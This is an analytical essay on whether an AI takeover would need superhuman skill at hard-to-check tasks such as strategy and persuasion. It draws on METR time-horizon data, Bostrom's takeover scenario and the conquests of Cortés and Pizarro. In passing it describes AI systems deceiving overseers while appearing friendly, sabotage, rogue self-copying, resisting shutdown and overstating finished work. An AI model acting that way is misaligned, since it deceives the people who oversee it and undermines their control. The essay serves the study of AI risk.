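# Whether AI takeover requires superhuman skill in domains that lack verifiers

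## What takeover, a verifier and a skill ceiling are

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over the world's key resources and decisions, against human wishes and beyond human power to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener in the early decades of computing. It also describes wide disagreement among today's experts. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

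AI systems have improved fastest at work whose results a machine can check, such as programming, mathematics and breaking into computers. They have improved more slowly at strategy, persuasion and long-range planning, where people often cannot tell for months or years whether a decision was good. Some writers hold that taking control of the world would require far better than human ability at those harder-to-check skills, so a lag there would protect humanity even if AI surpassed every living programmer. Others hold that checkable skills would be enough once very many copies of a system ran at high speed. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as taking over, as checkable and as better than human.

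### Takeover

Control, in the definition above, means command of the things that other power depends on: energy, computing hardware, weapons, money and the institutions that direct them. The control has to last. If an AI system seized a country's power grid and engineers won it back a week later, that would be a disaster but not a takeover. The AI must also hold control against human wishes. A government that lets software set its tariffs, but can switch the software off, is still in control. If a junta seizes a country with the help of obedient AI, that is a coup and not an AI takeover, because people end up holding the power.

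Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. AI systems might rule over a living humanity, and Bengio and colleagues list marginalisation next to extinction among the outcomes that some experts take seriously. An engineered disease might kill everyone and leave no AI system in charge, since data centres stop when nobody runs the power stations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a well-known takeover scenario, treated killing people as one move that an AI might make while taking over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, divides his scenario into four phases: researchers build a system that helps to improve itself; the system becomes the main contributor to its own improvement; it prepares in secret while appearing friendly; and it then acts openly, perhaps killing the humans first to remove opposition.

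Sabotage is narrower than takeover. A system commits it by corrupting its own assigned work, for example by planting a flaw in code or skewing a safety test. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, lists sabotage separately from other dangers. Its page for Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) describes testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for catastrophic risks through self-improvement, rogue replication (a model copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control) or sabotage. Sabotage may be a step towards takeover, but a saboteur needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to keep control of anything afterwards. Other catastrophes can also happen without lasting control. An automated cyberattack that shuts hospitals across a continent may kill many people, but the survivors still decide what happens next. Evidence about one of these outcomes is not automatically evidence about another.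 A demonstration that an AI can wreck a network bears directly on sabotage, but it bears on takeover only with a further account of how the damage would lead to lasting control.

The nearest established term is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This is broader than takeover, since it would include a self-copying program that nobody could delete, even if the program controlled nothing important. They concentrate on active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and set aside a passive kind, in which societies rely on AI for decisions until people can no longer control what happens. Passive loss of control becomes a takeover only when people want to take those decisions back and cannot.

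### Verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that quickly, cheaply and accurately determines whether an attempt at a task succeeded. A program that checks a finished Sudoku grid meets all three criteria. Other procedures meet only some of them. A long trial of a new diet may be accurate, but it takes years and a lot of money. A show of hands is fast and cheap but often wrong.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives a more detailed list of five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches true quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Fast checks correspond to speed, parallel checks to cost, and the first and fourth properties together to accuracy. The definition above doesn't include ranking, which gives training a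 smoother signal. Wei observes that trainers can get much of this benefit by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a checker scores each one, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. A fast, cheap checker allows many attempts, and an accurate one ensures that each shift goes in the right direction. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because researchers have measured progress mostly where measuring was easy. The mechanism still seems sound, but the proportionality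 is better read as a rule of thumb.

People can also build verifiers where none existed by doing the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of test cases for a program. A strong verifier takes a lot of care to build. In MirrorCode, for example, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI and METR, an AI system has to rebuild a whole program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read, using documentation and sample tests. *MirrorCode* accepts a solution only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark hides on average 34% of the tests from the system during the work, so a memorised table of answers fails, and scoring happens in a separate environment that does not contain the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

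Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilds failed one of 2,001 tests, so none of them passed every test. The model may also have seen the original open-source code during training, although Epoch AI found reasons to think that memorization was not the main explanation for the results. A strong verifier does not guarantee success. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score at launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex programs.

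Accuracy is the hardest of the three tests to judge from outside, because a bad verifier looks like a good one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can tell at a glance, so human judgement works as a verifier. The problem lies in what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging what a research paper implies can be one of these. On such tasks, training on human approval teaches a model to win approval, whether or not it is right. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing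 human evaluators that they were right but no better at being right.

Some of this gets corrected over time. Bowkis and colleagues note that physics has corrected its errors of judgement by testing hypotheses against the world, and that psychology, where tests are less conclusive, has done so less well. A verifiable domain is a field where most of the work has a verifier, such as coding with tests or formal proof. An unverifiable domain is a field where evidence of success is late, expensive or ambiguous, such as grand strategy. The difference is a matter of degree, and nearly every field contains both kinds of work.

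### Time horizons and Greenblatt's three tiers

To say how far ahead AI is in verifiable work, researchers need a unit. The usual one is the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

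p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of h if b equals 1. A 50% horizon of twelve hours does not mean that the AI works for twelve hours, or that it finishes half of every task. It means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that take people about that long.

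Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the claim that the best models now finish tasks of about one working week and the length doubles every 3.6 months. Both numbers are third-hand.

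Equal multiples on this scale are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI, but that difficulty does rise roughly evenly outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

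METR's suite, the basis for the best-known measure of AI progress, is also biased toward work that has a verifier, which matters for anything beyond software. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR as saying that in the original suite a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with, and very few tasks penalize mistakes.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that the measure nonetheless understates AI at the most checkable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) sorts tasks into three tiers:

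1. Tasks that the AI can check for itself, easily and cheaply, while it works.
2. Tasks that a developer can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the AI cannot easily check on the job.
3. Tasks that are harder to check at all.

On self-checkable tasks, the developer can train the model against the check, and the model can also check its own work by writing tests, running them, fixing what fails and repeating. Poor judgement matters less in this loop because the next round of tests exposes the mistake. On tasks that can be checked only in training, the model benefits from practice but cannot check its work as it goes. METR's tasks seem to fall largely in this middle tier, since METR can score the result but the model often cannot. This may explain why models do worse on METR's suite than on the most checkable work, even though the suite is full of verifiers. Greenblatt attributes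 most of the difference to which tasks the suite contains, including how easy they are to check and to improve step by step.

He estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. He had expected a gap of about 4 times, and he considers one well above 100 plausible. The estimate covers only tasks that need few new ideas. At 90% reliability he thinks the horizon is far shorter, and he expected it to be hours or days at the end of 2026. He put the 50% horizon on the easily checked tasks between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That range is consistent with his ratios, since 20 times METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six working weeks, and 100 times is about seven months.

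This is one researcher's judgement, based largely on his own runs with a scaffold (software that directs several AI agents). The runs included two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour, and on which the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He did not disclose the tasks, so others cannot repeat the test. MirrorCode gives partial independent support, since rebuilding its toolkit is the same kind of work at a similar scale. On an AI research task, where progress depended on finding good ideas, Greenblatt's agents made a few days to a little over a week of progress. In a companion piece, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

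Greenblatt also judges that the drop from self-checkable tasks to the middle tier is much larger than the drop from there to the hardest-to-check work. Later data cast some doubt on this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam collected figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google, 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would imply. At OpenAI they were 16 minutes long after Naam's correction for impossible or ambiguous requests, which is 33 times shorter. Greenblatt had estimated the gap between METR's suite and ordinary company tasks at 2 or 3 times. The units differ, because METR times capable programmers who are new to a task, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam's baseline is also an extrapolation. Still, the drop from scored benchmark tasks to ordinary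 work may be about as steep as the one Greenblatt found among software tasks.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

None of these measurements concerns taking over the world, so we also need to know which of the relevant skills have verifiers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence 8*, the usual starting point, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control, with their uses. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Here, superhuman skill means performance clearly above the best human individuals or teams, which is a lower bar. The table applies this lower bar to Bostrom's list, and the sorting is this report's judgement, based on speed, cost and accuracy.

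| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Work that has a verifier | Work that lacks one | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Finding a flaw and exploiting it on a test machine | Staying unnoticed in a defended network for months | Mostly verifiable |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Simulations, proofs, quick bench tests | New weapons and machines at full scale | Mixed, by field |
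| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Faster code, benchmark scores, small training runs | Choosing research directions; judging large, costly runs | Mixed |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Software written to a specification; trades that close the same day | Building and running firms over years | Mixed |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering what people do | Short conversations with a countable result | Keeping someone's loyalty while others warn against it | Mostly unverifiable |
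| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Games with fixed rules; forecasts for next month | Plans over years against opponents who adapt | Mostly unverifiable |

Intelligence amplification is the most important row, because skill at AI research might supply the other skills. *Superintelligence 8* mentions an AI that uses research skill to build its own social skills. The evidence is stronger for easily verified research tasks than for the rest. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It also reports METR's warning that the index it used covers easily verified tasks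 and may overstate the real gain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

Other results show the limits of what a verifier can do. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a contest with a clear score. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Two of the most active human contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. A verifier can show that an idea has failed, but researchers still have to come up with the next one. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom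 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's October 2026 figure for tasks of that length as 46%, up from 23% in March, and adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

Four cases are harder to sort. Hacking belongs at the top of the table when it is done on practice machines, where an exploit either works or does not, and the attacker can reset the machine and try again thousands of times. On a live target, the intruder still learns at once whether a login worked, but not whether someone has noticed or whether the server is a decoy set up to watch intruders. A failed attempt may also close the way in. An attacker with a faithful copy of the target's software can rehearse much of the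 work, but the defenders' habits are harder to copy.

The problem in laboratory science is different, because a well-run experiment gives an accurate answer but may take days or months and consume costly materials. A training run cannot gather millions of such answers, so AI cannot get the kind of practice that made it good at code. Researchers can still use experiments to correct their mistakes during a project, so a slow verifier limits the project's pace more than the quality of its final result. Verification time varies by field, from an hour for an enzyme assay to years for a drug trial.

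Persuasion is harder to verify than it looks. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to talk to an AI or a person, then count changed opinions or donations the same afternoon. Such a trial is a reasonable verifier for those outcomes. But a takeover would require different behavior, such as an engineer keeping a secret for a year or an officer disobeying orders while colleagues urge him to obey. The trial measures only a stand-in for that behavior, and how well it predicts the real behavior can't be checked quickly. Social manipulation therefore stays near the bottom of the table.

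A ten-year business plan is slow and expensive to verify, and the result is unreliable. Testing it means running a company for a decade, and the outcome also depends on luck, rivals and interest rates. Nobody can rerun the decade with a different plan to separate these causes. Quarterly targets give faster feedback, but a firm can meet every target for three years while following a plan that will ruin it. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman draw a similar distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A skill is hard to verify when the delay is long, the attempts are few and the result has many causes. Delay alone is not enough, since a forecast about next month can be checked next month.

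### The human-level ceiling

The human-level ceiling is the assumption that AI matches but does not surpass the best human experts in unverifiable domains. This is for the sake of argument, and it assumes more skill than AI has now, since METR found that models did worse than people at judgement tasks in November 2026. Greenblatt thinks that "taste" and "judgment" are improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks, though he acknowledges that this might change quickly.

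The ceiling limits how good any one piece of work can be, but not how many copies of a system run, how fast they run or how cheaply. A system under the ceiling could still match the best human strategist, negotiator and lawyer at the same time, which no person does. Verifiable work has no ceiling. In a field that mixes verifiable and unverifiable work, the ceiling applies only to the unverifiable steps, so an AI might write exploits that no human could write but judge a security team's mood no better than an experienced burglar. By stipulation, an AI that becomes superhuman at improving AI still cannot use that skill to produce superhuman strategy.

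A ceiling on skill is easy to confuse with a ceiling on how much skill people can measure. David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains the difference with chess. In 1970, grandmasters' grades of a program's moves would have tracked its strength well. By the late 1990s this method would have failed, because the moves that grandmasters approve are not always the moves that win. Programs kept improving, as the results of games between them show. Competition reveals skill above the human level, and so does proof, since mathematicians can check a rigorous argument that none of them could have found.

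Superhuman skill may go unnoticed where neither competition nor proof can demonstrate it. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. The doctors labeled the scan clear, so the detection lowers the system's score, and the system looks worse than the doctors unless someone follows the patient for a year. Tests graded by experts therefore cannot establish that a system has stopped at the human level, because a system well past that level would get much the same result.

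A limit on measurement can become a limit on skill when the same human grades are also used in training. If graders mark the correct diagnosis as an error, training pushes the system away from it. This is the best reason to expect a real skill ceiling in domains without verifiers, but a model can also carry abilities over from domains with good verifiers. Manheim expects that this might produce superhuman skill where nobody can easily check for it. The assumption at issue is a limit on skill itself, and a ceiling in test scores alone shows only a limit on measurement. The difference matters because a struggle for control would be a competition, and its result would reflect the system's true skill.

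### The exact question

A route is a sequence of steps by which an AI might reach takeover. The question is whether every workable route contains a step that needs superhuman skill in an unverifiable domain. One workable route whose steps in unverifiable domains need no more than expert human skill would make the answer no. That route would have to work from start to finish, so showing that its early steps would succeed is not enough.

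"Workable" means that the route has a real chance of success against people who resist, including AI-aided defenders, who are people and institutions that use their own AI systems against a hostile one. Much of the skill a takeover requires is needed to overcome this resistance. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's idea that a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated agent without opponents, could take over much of the accessible universe with no more intelligence than humans already have. By contrast, the skill needed to take over a planet full of opponents depends on how good they are.

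A skill can be useful, necessary or sufficient for takeover. Superhuman persuasion is useful if it raises the chance that some route succeeds, which hardly anyone would deny. It is necessary if every workable route fails without it. It is sufficient if a system that had it could take over regardless of what else it lacked, perhaps by persuading people to give it command of armies and laboratories. Evidence that a skill is useful is weak evidence that it is necessary, since another skill may serve the same purpose. A discussion note under *Superintelligence 8* makes this argument about the step in which an AI rapidly improves itself. Superhuman skill at AI research could be enough for that step, but so perhaps could human-level persuasion and a great deal of money, raised by hacking or trade. If that is right, an AI that lacks an uncheckable skill can use a checkable one to raise money and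 pay for help, though the note offers no evidence that money would buy enough help.

Superhuman skill may also be insufficient for takeover. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He wrote that an advanced computer might be to us what a human is to a mouse, but it might instead be what an elephant is to a mouse. Bengio and colleagues add that, whatever its capabilities, a system must also be inclined to use them against human intentions and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

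Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities would be required for loss of control. Their non-exhaustive list includes deception, persuasion, insight into other people's beliefs and motives, evasion of oversight, carrying out plans despite obstacles, and self-replication. Most of these lie towards the unverifiable end of the scale, and they do not specify whether a system would need them at the level of a competent person, the best expert or something beyond. They also count a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. Threat modelling means writing out, step by step, how a loss of control would happen, and without it nobody can test a claim about every route.

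## The argument that superhuman strategy is necessary

Nobody can list every route to takeover and check each one, so anyone who claims that all of them require superhuman strategy has to give a general reason. The usual reason is human opposition. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Takeover is a contest with people who respond to what the AI does.
2. Technical success gives an AI resources, such as money and computers, but resources are not yet control.
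3. Turning resources into control takes skill at predicting people, building coalitions and planning over years.
4. The AI must have more of this skill than the best human groups.

If all four premises hold for every workable route, an AI under the human-level ceiling cannot take over, however well it writes code or breaks into networks. Premises 1 to 3 show at most that an AI needs some strategic ability. Premise 4, the comparison with the best human groups, is needed to show that this ability must be above human level.

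The closest published statement of this view is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which a user named benwr had posted on the forum LessWrong by February 2025. Benwr thinks common milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" don't identify the abilities that would end human control, and proposes watching instead for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among humans, world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have this skill. It includes at least accurate prediction of people and groups, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and the ability to plan and acquire resources over years while adapting to events. An agent with these skills could do without many others, since it could, for example, pay or persuade a person to solve a Rubik's cube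 if it couldn't do so by hand.

The post also considers a possibility close to the human-level ceiling. A system that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people mostly from records rather than by practising on live people, so it might never reach superhuman strategy with realistic resources. According to benwr, this is possible in principle but not plausible.

### Opponents who respond

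Governments, companies and armies change their behaviour when they notice a threat, and they warn one another, whereas a protein does not change its shape in response to a scientist's plans. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore distinguish strategic competence from skill at tasks in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI might cause permanent catastrophe. They define strategic competence as the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when early actions fail. They argue that any scenario in which an AI keeps overcoming human countermeasures has to explain where the AI got these abilities.

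Opponents also get stronger over time. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology, just as inventing a gun does not make you very powerful if other people could have guns too. The commenter expects that by the time small groups can build very capable AI, many other capable systems will already exist, with a stake in preventing a takeover. This strengthens the first premise and raises the threshold in the fourth, since the AI would face AI-aided defenders.

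The premise is weakest where control passes gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in a passive loss of control, each decision to delegate may be reasonable, yet people can end up with formal authority and no real influence. The AI doesn't have to outwit anyone in the process. A contest comes only when people want the decisions back, and by then they are at their weakest, so the AI might need very little strategic skill. But delegation doesn't have to go that far. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and the institutions to change the arrangement.

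Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an error can have large consequences without any planning against human opposition, and that in a sufficiently vulnerable system one action could start failures that spread without any AI directing them. Catastrophe therefore does not require strategic competence, but a catastrophe need not be a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that their argument does not demonstrate that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe, and that this claim would need its own credible pathway. Their paper offers a framework for such arguments but no measurements.

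### From resources to control

An AI that empties a bank's accounts has money, but it doesn't have the bank's staff, the courts or the police. The second premise generalises from cases like this. Sienicki and Sienicki support part of it when they say that cognitive capability does not automatically confer physical, economic, institutional or political power. They write a system's potential for large effects on its own as

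Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

where C is capability, A is autonomy, X is access to the outside world, P is persistence over time and S is strategic competence. They leave the function g unspecified and do not assume that every factor must be high. The necessity argument can be restated as a much stronger claim about g, at least where the effect in question is takeover: if S stays at or below the human level, no increase in the other four factors is enough. Nothing in their framework supports that claim or rules it out.

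If strategy is a separate ability, AI could become very good at engineering before it becomes good at strategy, as Knight Lee (2024) suggested in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*. A poor strategist might try to take over too early and reveal itself. Seth Herd, replying to Lee, doubted that people could count on this. He expected a mind without the limits of biology to outpace humans fairly quickly in all domains. He thought it possible but moderately unlikely that a botched early attempt would alert people in time to avoid a second one. Under the human-level ceiling, AI would not outpace humans in strategy, but it would not be a bad strategist either, so it would be less likely to attempt a takeover too early.

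The main objection to the second premise is that some technical successes are already a form of control. Whoever controls the software that runs a power grid or a fleet of armed drones controls the machines without having to persuade anyone. Such cases become more common as people delegate more to software. Engineers may still shut down or rebuild the system, so this control lasts only if the AI can stop them. Whether it could do that with weapons or robots is as much a technical question as a strategic one. The premise is therefore convincing for stolen money and data, but much less so for weapons and automated industry.

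### Prediction, coalitions and long plans

People still do much of the world's physical work and staff its armies and power stations. An AI without a robot workforce would need many people to cooperate, or at least not interfere. It would have to judge who might help and who might report it, keep its helpers from turning on it or on each other, and pursue its aims for years as circumstances changed. These are the three capacities in benwr's list.

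Great ability can also make it harder to build a coalition. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a client who might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI if the client could trust only the human to be incapable of hacking the accounts. A takeover attempt would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the hacking skill that makes an AI useful to its allies also gives them a reason to fear it. Coalitions would still be possible, because people work with partners they distrust when they need them badly enough.

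The third premise specifies which skills are needed but not at what level, and it overlooks substitutes for them. Money can buy help without loyalty, and threats can secure cooperation for a while. An attacker who seizes the top of an existing hierarchy, as Pizarro did in Peru, can give orders through it, at least until subordinates stop obeying. It is also unclear how much persuasion an AI would need to recruit human allies, and whether superhuman skill at long-range planning would help at all. Still, any route that depends on human help seems to require some ability to predict people and plan ahead, so the premise is plausible if it requires only competence.

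### Better than the best human groups

The argument for the fourth premise starts with resources. People hold almost all of the world's resources, and a hostile AI would begin with few. If both sides were equally skilled at everything, the side with fewer resources would usually lose, so the AI needs an advantage. This reasoning is sound, but it does not show that the advantage must be in strategy. An AI that only equalled the best human strategists might have its advantage in hacking, weapons design or the number of copies at work. Defending the premise requires showing that no such advantage can make up for human-level strategy, and the other three premises do not show this.

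The fourth premise is stronger than benwr's own claim. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* dates existential risk to "no sooner than the development of strategically human-level artificial agents", and benwr expects the risk to follow soon after. The necessary condition is therefore human-level strategy. A ceiling at human level would block superhuman strategy, the threshold that benwr wants people to watch, but an AI at that ceiling would still meet the necessary condition.

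A defender of the necessity argument could reply that the danger follows soon after AI reaches the human level only because AI would quickly pass that level. If so, a ceiling at the human level would hold back the danger even though the condition had been met. The post does not say whether this is the reason. "No sooner than" also leaves open how much risk there would be at the human level, which could be none.

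The definition of strategic skill causes a second difficulty because it includes acquiring resources. One commenter, who wrote *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a related post about AI systems built for strategic thinking, imagined a small agent on a laptop. Nobody has aligned it with human interests or limited its abilities, but it has little money and achieves little. The commenter argued that humanity has surely not lost at that point. benwr replied that such an agent doesn't count, because strategic action depends on context, and an agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most strategically capable groups of humans. The commenter remained unconvinced and guessed that even those groups are not very powerful without many resources. The commenter thought a system that out-strategised humans and had, say, $10 billion could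 do "a fair bit of damage", which is well short of taking over.

"Strategically superhuman" can mean two things in this exchange. If it refers to skill alone, the claim that takeover requires it is substantive, and the post gives no argument that other advantages could not compensate for a lack of such skill. If it also covers the agent's resources and position, the claim is close to true by definition. Taking over means prevailing against every human group that resists, so a system that did so would nearly always have been better placed to act than any of them. The exceptions would be wins by luck, or wins against opponents who never used what they had. On this second reading, however, the human-level ceiling gives little protection, because it limits only skill. A system with the strategic skill of a good general and control of most of the world's weapons would qualify as strategically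 superhuman.

Another commenter objected that people will use AI to improve their own strategy, so the best human groups will get better and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever surpassing them. In reply, benwr said that human strategic capacity changes anyway, as it did when someone invented crowdfunding and made new kinds of coordination possible. Keeping that capacity ahead of AI was possible in principle, but it was not benwr's main hope because of "strategy-stealing", the idea that an AI can copy most methods that humans find for increasing their power. The exceptions would be changes to human beings themselves, such as brain implants or genetic enhancement. But people can copy an AI's strategies too. If they can use AI systems as strong as the hostile one, the hostile AI gains no lead in strategy, and people keep their lead in resources. The outcome then depends on whether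 defenders actually have such systems and trust them.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets a different requirement. It lays out a six-premise argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5% at first and above 10% a year later. His argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans on "some set of tasks" that grant significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. An AI that beat everyone at research and hacking but only equalled the best human strategists would therefore fit the definition.

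Carlsmith's other two properties do not require superhuman strategy either. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith suggests that a strategically aware system could answer, "about as well as humans can", questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. An AI under the ceiling could meet that standard.

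Carlsmith's definition shows only that a careful case for concern about AI takeover can be made without assuming superhuman strategy. It does not show that superhuman hacking or research would be enough. He says that he errs towards conditions that are necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and that some systems meeting his definition might not be all that threatening, even in aggregate. He also doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets a still lower condition, that some systems perform many important tasks "at or above human level", which an AI could meet without being superhuman at anything.

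### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups of people with only human ability have taken control of much larger societies. This is a partial test of whether takeover requires superhuman strategy. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo was arguing against what he later called a simplistic model of takeover, in which an AI that starts in a laboratory with few resources would need godlike intelligence or technology because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

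| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | About 500 on landing | 168 on arrival | Usually about 1,000 |
| Advantage in weapons | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Better ships, armour and cannon, though some enemies had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war, on both sides | A severe plague in the empire when he arrived | Played no part |
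| Local divisions | Subject peoples who resented Aztec rule | A civil war, and Inca generals who changed sides | Local conflicts that brought him allies |
| What he won | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire, secure only by 1572 | Strategic ports |

Local allies provided most of Cortés's manpower in Mexico. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up roughly one in a hundred of his army. Accounts of his original force differ. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, gives 600 men and 16 horses, while Kokotajlo gives about 500 men and 13 horses. The Spaniards won by joining a conflict in which many people already wanted the empire to fall, not by being stronger than the Aztecs and everyone else put together. This supports the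 premise that control requires coalitions, and shows that a coalition can supply strength its leader lacks.

Technology helped the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, but it is hard to say how much. The defenders had never met horses or gunpowder. Kokotajlo still thinks the Spaniards' technological advantage was far from decisive, because armoured men could be killed and gunpowder ran short. He asks the reader to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. The thought experiment is suggestive, but nobody can test it, and it leaves out the reputation of the distant kingdom that Cortés claimed to represent. Kokotajlo grants that this claim may have been crucial in getting the Spaniards an audience with the emperors.

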